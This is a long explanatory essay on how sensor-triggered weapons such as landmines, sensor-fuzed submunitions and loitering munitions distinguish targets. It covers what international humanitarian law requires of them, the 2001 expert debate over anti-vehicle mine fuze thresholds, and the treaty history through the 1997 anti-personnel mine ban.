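# Sensor-triggered weapons and the principle of distinction: from mine fuzes to learned target recognition

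## How a weapon can fire on a sensor reading, and what the law asks of it

Sensor-triggered weapons fire when a sensor reading matches a stored description of a target, and no person judges that reading first. Land mines are the most familiar example. Others include anti-armour munitions that scan the ground as they fall, drones that circle an area until they pick up an enemy radar, and the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. Each of these weapons contains a classifier, a mechanism that sorts what the sensor detects into targets and everything else. The classifier can be as simple as the spring in a mine, or it can be image-recognition software trained on data about targets, as in some recent weapons.

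International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, permits attacks only against combatants and military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. Lawyers call this rule distinction. A soldier firing a rifle can try to apply it to each shot, but a soldier laying a mine has to apply it before the target arrives, through a mechanism that responds to weight.

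### A place and time, or a kind of thing

In *Target Profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes, managing director of the British organisation Article 36 (named after the treaty article on weapons review, described below), contrasted sensor-triggered weapons with traditional ones, building on a remark by the researcher Heather Roff. Traditional guns, shells and bombs apply force to a "where and when". A gunner fires after concluding that a target is at a certain place and will still be there when the shell lands. The shell needs no description of the target, so the gunner can attack anything that has a location. The intelligence may be false or the shell may miss, but a person has decided that force should land at that place and time.

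A soldier who lays a mine chooses a patch of ground and a kind of event that will set the mine off, but cannot say when it will explode or who will be standing over it. The mine explodes when its sensor registers an event of that kind. Moyes puts naval mines, missile-defence systems and sensor-fuzed anti-armour weapons in the same class. Some guided missiles also belong to this class, but others do not. If an operator picks out one particular radar signal and the missile homes on it, a person has chosen the object, though not the exact point of impact, and Moyes puts such weapons in a separate category.

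Every sensor-triggered weapon runs through the same steps. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, the weapon analyses the data by comparing them with a set of conditions, and if the data meet those conditions, it applies force at that time and place. Moyes calls this the sensor-analysis-force process. In a pressure mine, the sensor is a plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the force is the explosion. A missile-defence gun may put many layers of computation between the radar and the trigger, but it follows the same order. A person starts the process, which then runs without human involvement over some area and for some length of time, which is a few seconds for certain munitions and can be years for a mine.

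The conditions in the analysis step make up the target profile. The profile is based on weight for many landmines, heat and shape for some anti-armour munitions, sound for some torpedoes, and radar signature for some counter-missile systems. Such weapons appeal to armed forces because they can hit something whose position nobody knows, react faster than a person could, and keep an area covered after everyone has left it.

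### What the profile catches

An engineer who writes a target profile starts from an idea, such as "enemy soldier" or "tank", and has to express it in quantities the sensor measures. Moyes draws the result as two overlapping circles, one containing the things the user intends to attack and the other the things that match the profile. Where the circles overlap, the weapon does what its user hoped. Outside the overlap are things that match the profile but that nobody meant to attack, and intended targets that do not match it.

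How closely a weapon's target profile fits its intended targets varies widely. An anti-personnel mine senses only pressure, so farmers, cattle and passing cars can match its profile just as enemy soldiers do. A weapon tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships may have a profile that almost nothing else matches. Even then, Moyes argues, a profile only approximates what the user has in mind. The weapon responds the same way to everything that matches, and only a person who knows the intention behind it can judge whether an explosion was a success or a mistake. An unintended match becomes more likely the longer the weapon stays active and the more things pass by.

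The same problem arises whenever a measurement has to stand in for something else. Suppose a bus company lets children under twelve ride free. Drivers don't have time to check birth certificates, so they charge anyone taller than a line painted on the door frame. Height is a proxy feature, which the driver can measure and which tracks age fairly well. The line is the threshold. A tall ten-year-old who has to pay is a false positive, and a short fourteen-year-old who rides free is a false negative. Raising the line means wrongly charging fewer ten-year-olds but letting more fourteen-year-olds ride free, and lowering it does the reverse. No line eliminates both errors, and a more accurate ruler would help little, because some ten-year-olds are taller than some fourteen-year-olds. Checking for a school uniform as well might reduce both errors, but a uniform is also only a proxy for age.

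In a weapon, a false positive means firing at something outside the intended class of targets, and a false negative means failing to fire at something inside it. Moyes describes a tradeoff between these errors. A very narrow profile will miss real targets whose readings are slightly off, while a crude one will also match other things, so its user may have to be much stricter about where the weapon operates. Where software computes how closely a reading resembles the profile, the threshold is the degree of confidence that a match must reach. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that people set this threshold before launch. In that sense, a person has already decided how to balance the two errors, even if no one saw it as a decision about civilians.

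A commander therefore needs to know what can trigger a weapon as well as what it is meant to attack. Moyes imagines a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines, which a commander intends to use against enemy armour. On a road that civilians also use, cars and lorries will trigger it too. If it fires only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. Moyes finds it wholly unsatisfactory for a commander to plead afterwards that nobody had mentioned the civilian vehicles. Testers share responsibility for informing the commander. If they try the weapon only against tanks and then report that it attacks tanks, they leave out the other things that can trigger it.

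### Mines, sensor-fuzed submunitions and loitering munitions

Mines are one of three families of weapon that put these ideas into practice. They lie in place until something sets them off. A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. Anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines differ mainly in the pressure that sets them off and the size of the charge.

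Sensor-fuzed submunitions are small munitions that a shell or bomb releases over a target area. Each one scans the ground beneath it and fires at an object that matches its target profile. In a podcast that Article 36 recorded in March 2021, Moyes said that existing scanning weapons work over perhaps a few hectares of ground, for only a few seconds.

Loitering munitions fly over an area while looking or waiting for a target, then strike it. An operator chooses the target for some of them, but the Israeli Harpy can search for radar emissions, compare them with a library of hostile signatures and attack a match without an operator.

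A mine is a victim-activated weapon because it stays passive until a person or object disturbs it. A submunition or a Harpy is a target-activated weapon because it searches for its target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, emphasizes this difference. The user of a searching weapon picks a category of target, and the weapon finds a particular member of it. A mine only reacts, and Sari adds that mines typically apply no discriminating criteria. That seems too strong, since an anti-vehicle mine that stays inert under a hare and explodes under a tractor has applied a criterion, though a crude one. But it does not search for targets or choose between candidates. This difference bears on whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon, which most official definitions describe as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

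A more important difference for distinction may be what each weapon is exposed to, and for how long. A submunition senses whatever is on a few hectares in the seconds after someone chose to fire there, while a mine senses everyone who passes for as long as it works, including people who arrive after the war has moved on. A classifier with the same faults would therefore do very different amounts of harm in the two weapons.

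### The rules on targets

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its basic rule, distinction, requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) cites the official commentary on the treaty, which describes this rule as the foundation of the codified laws of war.

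Under the treaty, an object is a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is a civilian object.

Much depends on which of the four words in the first part applies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based body that works to promote and strengthen IHL, discusses them at length in its 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, since updated. According to the paper, tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature. Their contribution to the fighting varies little from day to day. A military objective by use is a normally civilian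 object that temporarily serves a military function, such as a lorry an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front. When the army returns the lorry, it becomes a civilian object again, though it looks the same. Purpose means intended future use. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross can qualify, but only someone who knows the enemy's plans can tell.

The ICRC compares two weapons to show what this means for a target profile. One responds to the signature of a particular type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and it may well strike a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. The first profile is much safer, but the second part of the test still applies. A burnt-out tank keeps the rough outline of a tank, but an army usually gains nothing by destroying it again.

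Additional Protocol I also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which it sorts into three types:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires.

The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* concludes that state practice has made this definition customary law in both international and non-international armed conflicts, so it applies beyond the treaty's parties.

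The ICRC (2014) distinguishes an indiscriminate attack, which depends on how someone uses a weapon, from a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. A soldier who fires an accurate rifle blindly into a village, for example, makes an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC holds that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature unless its users can comply with IHL in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A commander can still use a weapon that meets this standard unlawfully. If a commander sends one to find enemy troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles are likely to trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate. It takes the same view if a commander activates such a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it.

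The phrase "specific military objective" is difficult to apply to sensor-triggered weapons because their users aim at a class of things. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2023), reports that some argue a class of targets is specific enough, while others argue that, at least for autonomous weapons, the phrase must mean one particular target. On the strict reading, it is hard to see how any weapon that selects its own target from a class could be lawful, yet states have used missile defences that do this for decades. That history favours the looser reading, but the evidence is limited because those weapons mostly fire at incoming missiles with few civilians nearby. The looser reading also makes it more important that the target profile matches the class.

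People who plan or decide on an attack must also take precautions, including target verification, which means doing everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful. "Feasible" allows for what is practicable in battle, an allowance that does not apply to the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks, which the ICRC (2020) describes as absolute. The same people must refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Well before any attack, Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

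### Legal status has no signature

Civilian and combatant are legal statuses. Combatants are, broadly, the members of a party's armed forces, and civilians are the people outside them. Military medical personnel and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are neither combatants nor civilians, and IHL protects them separately. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection once they are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. These distinctions depend on membership, conduct and intention, which no sensor measures, so every target profile has to rely on proxies such as weight, temperature or shape.

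The ICRC gives examples in which the proxies fail even though the sensor works perfectly. A civilian stealing weapons from a military base may make the same movements whether the motive is private gain or helping the enemy, but only in the second case is the thief taking a direct part in hostilities and a lawful target for as long as that lasts. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same readings as one who is about to shoulder the rifle and shoot. Some states take a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or stumble towards the enemy line for help. A person's status can also change within seconds, long after the user has activated the weapon.

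For military objectives by nature, the difficulty is recognition. The Lieber Institute article gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Lawyers can settle in advance that these are military objectives by nature, but not whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Better sensors and software can reduce recognition errors, but they cannot settle the status of a requisitioned lorry, because even a device that recognised lorries perfectly would not reveal whose lorry it was or what the army was using it for at the time.

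People cannot sense legal status directly either. A sentry infers it from proxies such as uniforms, weapons and behaviour, and sentries make terrible mistakes. The ICRC acknowledges that these judgements are already complex for human beings. Still, a sentry can use any relevant sign, including one nobody thought to list beforehand, and can wait for more information. The target profile in an older weapon contains only what somebody encoded in advance, and the ICRC argues that the list of signs of protection is endless. How much this limitation matters probably depends on the target. It seems to matter very little for a submarine in open water and a great deal for a person with raised arms.

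Designers could try to program a weapon to recognise some signs of protection, so that it attacks a vehicle of a certain heat and shape unless, for example, a medical emblem is close by. Moyes is wary of this. IHL presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, and a list of protected signs reverses that presumption because it leaves civilians to identify themselves in a form the sensor can register. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. Commanders might also rely on the list and use the weapon where they otherwise would not. Moyes is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because protected objects can appear there in only a few ways and a designer can allow for them.

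Armed forces have mostly controlled the surroundings in which they use these weapons. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. Under those conditions a crude classifier may do little harm, because there is almost nothing nearby that it could mistake for a target. Moyes thinks that a weapon aimed at people could perhaps be lawful only in an area from which civilians are effectively excluded, and notes that even this would not protect a wounded soldier inside the area. Armed forces have used mines far less restrictively, however, and the ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable.

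## What a mine's fuze can and cannot tell apart

A mine's fuze is its classifier because it determines when the mine detonates. In March 2001 the ICRC brought government and demining experts to Geneva for two days to discuss the fuzes of anti-vehicle mines. Many states had agreed to ban anti-personnel mines four years earlier, but some anti-vehicle mines also explode when a person steps on them or brushes past. For each type of fuze, the experts considered what could set it off and whether a better design would spare people on foot.

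The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) mostly summarises the views of unnamed experts, which the ICRC did not necessarily share, and gives few measurements. Still, the experts had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of these fuzes. Canada, Britain and the Czech Republic all sent experts and had anti-vehicle mines in their own stocks.

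### Pressure fuzes and the 150 kg floor

A pressure fuze responds to the force pushing down on the mine. Manufacturers state the firing pressure in kilograms, meaning the force of a stationary weight. The ICRC reports that some anti-vehicle mines fired at 10, 25, 30, 45 or 50 kg. A mine that fires at 10 kg would explode under a toddler, and one that fires at 50 kg would explode under most adults.

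Some of the experts strongly recommended that no anti-vehicle mine should fire at less than 150 kg. Someone at the meeting also estimated the weight of the lightest military transport, a dispatch rider on a motorbike. The soldier, with weapon and equipment, came to 75 kg and the motorbike to between 100 and 150 kg, for a total of 175 to 225 kg. On these figures, 150 kg looks like a sensible threshold, because it is twice the weight of the soldier on foot and 25 kg below the lowest estimate for the soldier on a motorbike.

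Germany reasoned similarly the next year, when parties to the CCW were discussing new rules on anti-vehicle mines. Germany's *Sensitive Fuses for Anti Vehicle Mines* (2002) is a form for other states to fill in, with a pressure fuze as the worked example. The example puts the limit for risk to people at 90 kg and adds a safety factor of 100 per cent, which gives a recommended threshold of 180 kg.

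Figures like 75 and 90 kg describe a person standing still. A runner's foot briefly pushes on the ground much harder, because it has to stop the body's fall as well as carry its weight. In May 2001, two months after the Geneva meeting, the campaign group Landmine Action presented research on this done with Loughborough University. According to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002), the research showed that a person who runs, skips or gets down from a truck can press down with far more than the equivalent of 150 kg.

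Two of the Loughborough measurements appear in *Mines other than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2012), a brief from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). A 30 kg eight-year-old boy running downhill in shoes can produce a force of 146 kg, nearly five times his weight. A running man can produce 213 kg.

These forces overlap with the weights of the lightest targets, so moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other, as with the height line on the bus. The threshold must be above 213 kg to keep the running man from setting off the mine, but no higher than 175 kg if the lightest motorcyclist is to set it off. At 150 kg, the boy falls 4 kg short of setting off the mine, but the man sets it off. At Germany's 180 kg, the man still sets it off and the lightest motorcyclist already does not. At 220 kg, neither runner sets it off, but nearly all of the motorbikes it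 was supposed to stop can also pass over it safely.

The exact size of the overlap is uncertain. GICHD took the Loughborough figures from a 2004 discussion paper by three non-governmental organisations, and its brief gives neither the man's weight nor the number of people tested. A buried fuze may also respond differently to a brief footfall than to a steady load. The motorbike figures are totals, and a mine under one wheel would carry only about half the load. A wheel presses harder when it hits a bump than at rest, but halving the load still brings the lightest vehicles closer to people on foot. Better measurements might therefore show a larger overlap.

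How well a pressure fuze separates people from vehicles also depends on how light a vehicle the army wants to hit. An army willing to let motorbikes pass could set the threshold well above 213 kg, and some mines already have such thresholds. Human Rights Watch lists an Argentine type that fires at 300 kg, a Czech one at 330 kg and Chinese ones at 300 to 800 kg. It also lists a Brazilian type at 60 to 140 kg, a range that includes the ordinary weight of adults.

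### Objections to a fixed number

Some experts at the meeting thought a definitive limit would be hard to set, because the pressure that fires a mine in the field can differ greatly from the manufacturer's figure. The wide published ranges make this plausible. Human Rights Watch gives 120 to 400 kg for two widely used Soviet types, so a person laying one of these mines cannot tell from the range whether a runner would set it off.

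In the CCW talks, Canada's *Overview of Fuzes, Sensors and Recommendations for Best Practice* (2003) asked for the deletion of every numerical threshold from the proposed guidance. Canada feared that a number given only as an example would become a baseline with no sound engineering behind it. It also argued that any threshold becomes suspect once a mine leaves the factory's quality control, because age, weather, storage and handling affect the fuze. This is a good reason to distrust a threshold close to the forces people exert, but it seems a weaker reason to have no number, since states could have allowed a larger margin.

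Another objection in Geneva concerned vehicles that press very lightly on the ground. Reconnaissance vehicles can redistribute their weight to cross soft ground, and in some circumstances they exert less pressure than a person. Objectors argued that if states set a minimum pressure for fuzes, armies would develop vehicles that stayed below it and the mines would become useless. The reply was that such vehicles were possible, since Rhodesia had built one, the "Pookie", with a ground-bearing pressure of only 2.5 kg, but that hardly anyone would pay to rebuild entire transport fleets to get under a threshold for mines. This answers the concern about fleets but not the one about reconnaissance vehicles, which may already press too lightly to set off the mines.

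A more promising approach was to measure the area under pressure as well as the force. A tracked vehicle presses lightly at each point but over a large area, whereas a foot concentrates its force on a small one. The experts knew of a mine that needed 150 to 200 kg spread across 30 centimetres of the fuze. A runner landing on a heel might supply enough force but would cover much less of the plate. The experts proposed that, where possible, designers should make fuzes require pressure over a significant area as well as a minimum force.

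The area requirement lasted longer in the negotiations than the specific minimum force. Germany's *Sensitive Fuses for Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2003), which drew on data from 19 states, suggested a minimum of 1,500 to 1,800 newtons (roughly 150 to 180 kg), but only as an example. Two years later, the coordinator of the talks put forward a new draft on "mines other than anti-personnel mines" (MOTAPM), the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Proposals and Ideas on MOTAPM in the Group of Governmental Experts* (2005). It kept the preference for a wide area but asked only for a minimum force "appropriate for the intended target". Someone designing a mine to target motorbikes could follow that advice and still produce one that a runner would set off.

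The ICRC later recalled that states had not contested the analysis of fuzes, although they never adopted the instrument that contained it. The ICRC's presentation slides, *Article 2 AP Mine Definition* (2008), explained "intended target" as a vehicle, not a person. At least one state, Zambia, did keep a numerical limit. Its 2003 law prohibits pressure fuzes that operate below 150 kg, according to Landmine Monitor (2005), which tracks how states treat mines.

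Some governments doubted that sensitive fuzes were causing much harm. The United Kingdom (2003) told a committee of the 1997 treaty that evidence for the humanitarian concerns had generally not been provided. The Loughborough work does not really answer this, because it measured how hard people can push on the ground and did not count how many people had set off anti-vehicle mines on foot. Nine years later GICHD was still calling for more systematic data on the harm these mines do.

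### Wires, rods and remote sensors

The experts judged the other fuzes by the same test, whether a person on foot could set them off.

| Fuze | What it measures | Can it separate a person from a vehicle? | Practice proposed in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Downward force | Only partly by force; better if the load must cover a wide area | At least 150 kg (some experts); pressure over a significant area |
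| Tripwire | A pull of 1 to 4 kg on a wire | No | Never as the only fuze (several experts) |
| Breakwire | The breaking of a fine wire or the crushing of a fibre-optic cable | Fine wire, no; cable, only as a first filter | Never as the only fuze |
| Tilt rod | A push of about 1.5 to 21 kg against an upright rod | No | Replacement with multi-sensor fuzes (several experts) |
| Magnetic | Metal nearby, or a change in the magnetic field | Yes, if the threshold is high | No response to less metal than a vehicle contains; a second fuze as well |
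| Acoustic | Sound | Yes, with suitable design | No response to voices or footsteps; never alone |
| Seismic | Vibration in the ground | Depends on the design | No response to footsteps; never alone |
| Infrared | Heat, or the interruption of a beam | Heat, yes; a beam alone, no | Never alone |
| Combined | Two or three kinds of signal | Better than single sensors | Wider use |

Tripwires, fine breakwires and tilt rods all respond to a light touch, so a person can set them off as easily as a lorry can. The experts saw no way to design a militarily useful tripwire that a person would not set off, and they found no sign that tripwires served any specific purpose on anti-vehicle mines. Several thought that a mine with a tripwire as its only fuze should count as an anti-personnel mine.

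Tilt rods were harder to give up. A pressure fuze needs a wheel or track to pass directly over it, while a tilt rod responds to any part of a vehicle's width. It also works in snow and ice, where battery-powered mines are less reliable. But the experts found it hard to imagine a tilt rod that could do this without also responding to people, and they noticed that armies were starting to remove them. Human Rights Watch reports that Britain destroyed 21,200 tilt-rod fuzes in 1995 and 1996, and that Canada, France, Hungary and Mali had destroyed theirs or promised to. In 2002, eleven other parties to the 1997 treaty reportedly still held some, as did the Czech Republic, which planned to phase them out.

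Magnetic and infrared fuzes can distinguish people from vehicles more easily, because a person carries little metal and body heat differs from engine heat. A magnetic fuze also needs a high threshold for purely military reasons, since a sensitive one would go off when a tank drove past the mine instead of over it. In theory, a metal probe, a mine detector or a transmitting radio could set one off, and manufacturers' material warned people to keep away. The experts thought this unlikely in practice, since nobody would want an expensive mine, built to destroy a tank worth millions of dollars, to explode under a passer-by carrying a little metal.

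That argument depends on what a manufacturer would want, but manufacturers can fail to build what they want. The experts themselves knew of a mine with a heat sensor that, because of bad manufacturing, either a person or a vehicle could set off. States also reached different conclusions about the same mine. Italy decided that the MIFF, a scatterable mine with a magnetic fuze, was an anti-personnel mine and planned to destroy its stock. Human Rights Watch reports that Germany, which also held the MIFF, had apparently decided that it was not.

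A sensor's design can matter more than its general type. An infrared sensor that detects heat may be able to ignore people, but one that reacts when something interrupts its beam works like a tripwire. Some experts wanted designers to avoid the beam type, particularly as the only fuze.

The experts discussed acoustic and seismic fuzes mainly as parts of larger systems, because they could not name a mine that relied on either one alone. They considered it technically feasible to tell a vehicle from a person by sound. Ground vibration was less useful by itself, because a seismic sensor could detect that something was nearby but could not locate it precisely.

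### Combining sensors

Designers usually combined two sensors, such as a magnetic sensor with one for sound or ground vibration, and sometimes three. In many of these fuzes, the sensors work in sequence. For example, on some mines that fire from the side of a road, a vehicle crushes a fibre-optic cable, which activates a second sensor. The mine explodes only if that sensor also registers a match.

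A person who passes one of these checks will often fail the other. A running man may press as hard as a motorbike, but he carries less metal. The experts therefore wanted double sensors used more widely to tell people from vehicles, and they considered triple sensors better still. A narrower profile also misses more real targets. The ICRC's summary does not discuss this or give error rates for any combination of sensors. The experts' confidence came mostly from the fuzes' purpose and price, which gave manufacturers little reason to let them fire at anything except the intended target.

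Two sensors also protect people only while both are working. Canada pointed out that a tripwire, breakwire or tilt rod cannot reset itself. Once a person or animal has set one off, the mine depends entirely on the second sensor. A fibre-optic cable avoids this problem because it can recover after being crushed.

States did not make combined sensors a general requirement. In its 2003 survey, Germany listed pressure sensors and fibre-optic cables among the fuzes that did not seem to need a second sensor, although the experts in Geneva had advised against using the cables alone. The coordinator's 2005 draft encouraged multi-sensor fuzes in all future production "to the extent feasible", but still allowed single sensors that met the recommended practice. Cost may partly explain this, since the experts described multi-sensor fuzes as very expensive.

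### Military and civilian vehicles

Most of this work concerned people on foot. The experts offered much less to protect civilians in vehicles, whom the principle of distinction also covers. They thought a magnetic fuze would almost certainly fire at an ordinary civilian car or a farm vehicle such as a tractor. They proposed a second fuze to confirm that a vehicle was present, but this would not distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones.

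Adding sensors helps when a false target resembles the real one in only one respect. But a tractor is heavy, contains a lot of metal, makes noise, shakes the ground and gives off heat, so it can match a vehicle profile on every sensor. Raising the pressure threshold would not solve this problem either, because a loaded civilian lorry weighs far more than a soldier on a motorbike, and a tracked military vehicle may exert less pressure at any one point than a family car.

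Germany's 2003 survey put magnetic sensors in its safest category, fuzes that "seem to be reasonably risk-free", but its entry for those sensors warned of a "continuous high level of risk to civilian vehicles". The two statements are consistent only if the category refers only to the risk to people on foot. Germany's *Observations on Pertinent Issues Related to Mines Other than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2005) made this limit explicit. It said that recommended practice on fuzes could and should deal with telling a person from a vehicle, but "not the issue of distinguishing between civilian vehicles and military vehicles".

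A fuze may be able to tell a tank from a car, because the two differ in weight, sound, heat and magnetic field. Germany and Canada both recommended that designers match fuzes to the signature of the intended target. Most cars might well pass a fuze built for tanks without triggering it. But this works only if the army accepts a narrow class of targets. If it also wants to stop lorries and motorbikes, the fuze has to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones that may be the same model.

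Russia was more optimistic, arguing in a 2006 paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts that fuzes which reliably identify military vehicles make anti-vehicle mines highly selective, and that experience in war had confirmed this. The paper also gave casualty figures from Chechnya, where explosive objects other than anti-personnel mines and home-made devices caused only 12 per cent of the losses. But those figures cover military personnel, so they cannot show how often anti-vehicle mines spared civilian vehicles.

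Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) took the opposite view. It called the weight needed to trigger a mine "a very poor proxy for military status" and said it was very difficult for any technology to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The evidence from Geneva supports the point about weight. The judgement about technology seems right for lorries and cars but perhaps too pessimistic for tanks.

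A mine that doesn't go off under pedestrians can still kill civilians, as happened in Cambodia. GICHD describes fields in the north-west of the country where people had walked and farmed by hand for years without setting off the anti-vehicle mines beneath them, probably in part because some of the mines lay fairly deep. As the region grew more prosperous, farmers bought tractors, and the tractors detonated the mines, in many cases with ten or more people on board. The fuzes had always been able to fire under a farm vehicle, but there had been few tractors to set them off.

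The experts in Geneva had a related problem with anti-handling devices, which detonate a mine when somebody tries to move or clear it. Several thought it would be technically difficult to distinguish tampering from an accidental knock, because the device detects movement but not the reason for it. They struggled to suggest a specific design that would protect civilians and keep the device's military function. Many focused instead on limiting how long the mine stays active. Some noted that military doctrine was moving towards four to six days for mines scattered from a distance, though there was doubt that the mechanisms for deactivating them would be as reliable as their manufacturers predicted.

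Article 36 reached a similar conclusion about vehicles. If a fuze cannot avoid responding to civilians, the remaining way to protect them is to keep them away from the mine, through fences, warnings or a short active life. Even if a mine reliably switches itself off after a few days, a tractor driver is safe from it only by staying away until then.

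## How the law came to ban some mines and only restrict others

Governments set time limits for mines in 1907, almost a century before the experts in Geneva compared fuzes. That treaty, the first on mines, covers mines at sea. It allows mines that explode under any ship that strikes them, but its time limits are meant to keep mines from remaining dangerous after they have served their purpose. Later treaties restricted where armies could lay land mines. In 1997 more than a hundred states signed a ban on anti-personnel mines, which they defined as mines designed to explode when a person touches or approaches them. These states still disagree about what "designed" means, and some anti-vehicle mines are legal under only one interpretation.

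### Contact mines at sea

To protect peaceful shipping, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 restricted automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull touches them. The governments that drafted it stated in the preamble that they could not, as things stood, forbid these mines. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, and an anchored mine had to do so as soon as it broke loose. Belligerents also promised to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless after a limited time. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to tell shipowners where it was as soon as "military exigencies" allowed.

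None of these rules affects what sets the mine off. A contact mine explodes whether a warship or a grain ship hits it, so the treaty limits where and for how long a merchant crew might run into one. Its only rule about targets prohibits laying contact mines off an enemy's coasts and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" makes that rule easy to evade, since a government can nearly always claim that it also hoped to hit warships.

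The treaty binds belligerents only if all of them are parties, and according to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since. Its text covers only mines triggered by contact, which leaves out the influence mines that navies later adopted, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. The article nevertheless concludes that the treaty has shaped the customary law on sea mines.

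### Fences, records and timers

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980), or Protocol II of the CCW, set specific rules for land mines. It prohibits their indiscriminate use, which it defines as placing mines that are neither on nor directed against a military objective, delivering them by a method that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or placing them when excessive civilian harm should be expected. An army therefore applies the principle of distinction once, to the ground it mines, before anyone walks across it.

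The 1980 rules were fairly loose around towns and villages. Where ground combat was neither under way nor imminent, an army could lay mines by hand only close to an enemy military objective or with measures to protect civilians. The protocol's examples of these measures were warning signs, sentries and fences, and a sign alone might have been enough. Mines scattered by artillery or aircraft had to land in an area that was or contained a military objective. The army also had to either record their location accurately or fit each one with a mechanism to neutralise it, so an army with good records could scatter mines that stayed live for decades.

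UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, recounts how mines became a growing problem worldwide. In May 1996 states adopted a stricter version, the amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996). An army that lays ordinary anti-personnel mines by hand must either use mines that both self-destruct and self-deactivate, or put them in a marked area that is monitored by soldiers and has a fence or other barrier that effectively keeps civilians out. Anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance must always self-destruct and self-deactivate. Self-destruction blows the mine up after a set time. As a back-up, self-deactivation permanently disables the mine when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out.

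The protocol's Technical Annex sets two numerical limits:

- no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days after an army lays them;
- no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days, counting the effect of the back-up.

If an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines, the annex allows up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct in the first month and up to ten to still work after four months. If 1,000 do fail, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them within those four months.

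Both limits concern how long mines stay live, not how well a mine distinguishes civilians from soldiers. On the first day, all 10,000 mines could explode under a child as readily as under a soldier and still meet the standard. The limits can still save a great many lives. If the same number of people pass every day, a mine that lasts 30 days encounters less than half a per cent of the people it would encounter in 20 years. The benefit is even larger where most civilians return only after the fighting ends.

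These protections have weaknesses. The duty to guard a fenced minefield lapses if enemy action forces the army out and makes compliance impossible, which is also when civilians are most likely to find the minefield unattended. States could postpone the time limits for up to nine years for mines they had already made, and Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records a declaration by Belarus under that clause in 2004. Timers can also fail. According to GICHD's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2015), Colin King of the consultancy Fenix Insight warned a meeting in Geneva that no test can simulate the conditions these mechanisms are exposed to in war. He considered self-deactivation the most reliable safeguard and recommended combining several safeguards.

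The 1996 rules are much weaker for anti-vehicle mines. Those scattered from a distance must have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise them and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible", and the numerical limits do not apply. GICHD reports that the rules do not limit how long hand-laid anti-vehicle mines stay live, and do not require them to be kept inside marked areas or to be detectable with a metal detector. ICRC's *Anti-vehicle mines* (2002) explains that negotiators gave priority to anti-personnel mines and ran out of time. The ICRC also found that hand-laid mines accounted for most of the recent incidents with anti-vehicle mines.

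### The ban of 1997

The CCW works by consensus, and in 1996 its members could not agree to prohibit anti-personnel mines altogether. Governments that wanted a ban negotiated a separate treaty outside the CCW. They concluded it in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa that December, according to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page by Cambodia's mine action centre (CMAC). The United States took part in the Oslo talks but never joined the treaty. The Arms Control Association reports that its last-minute amendments were overwhelmingly rejected.

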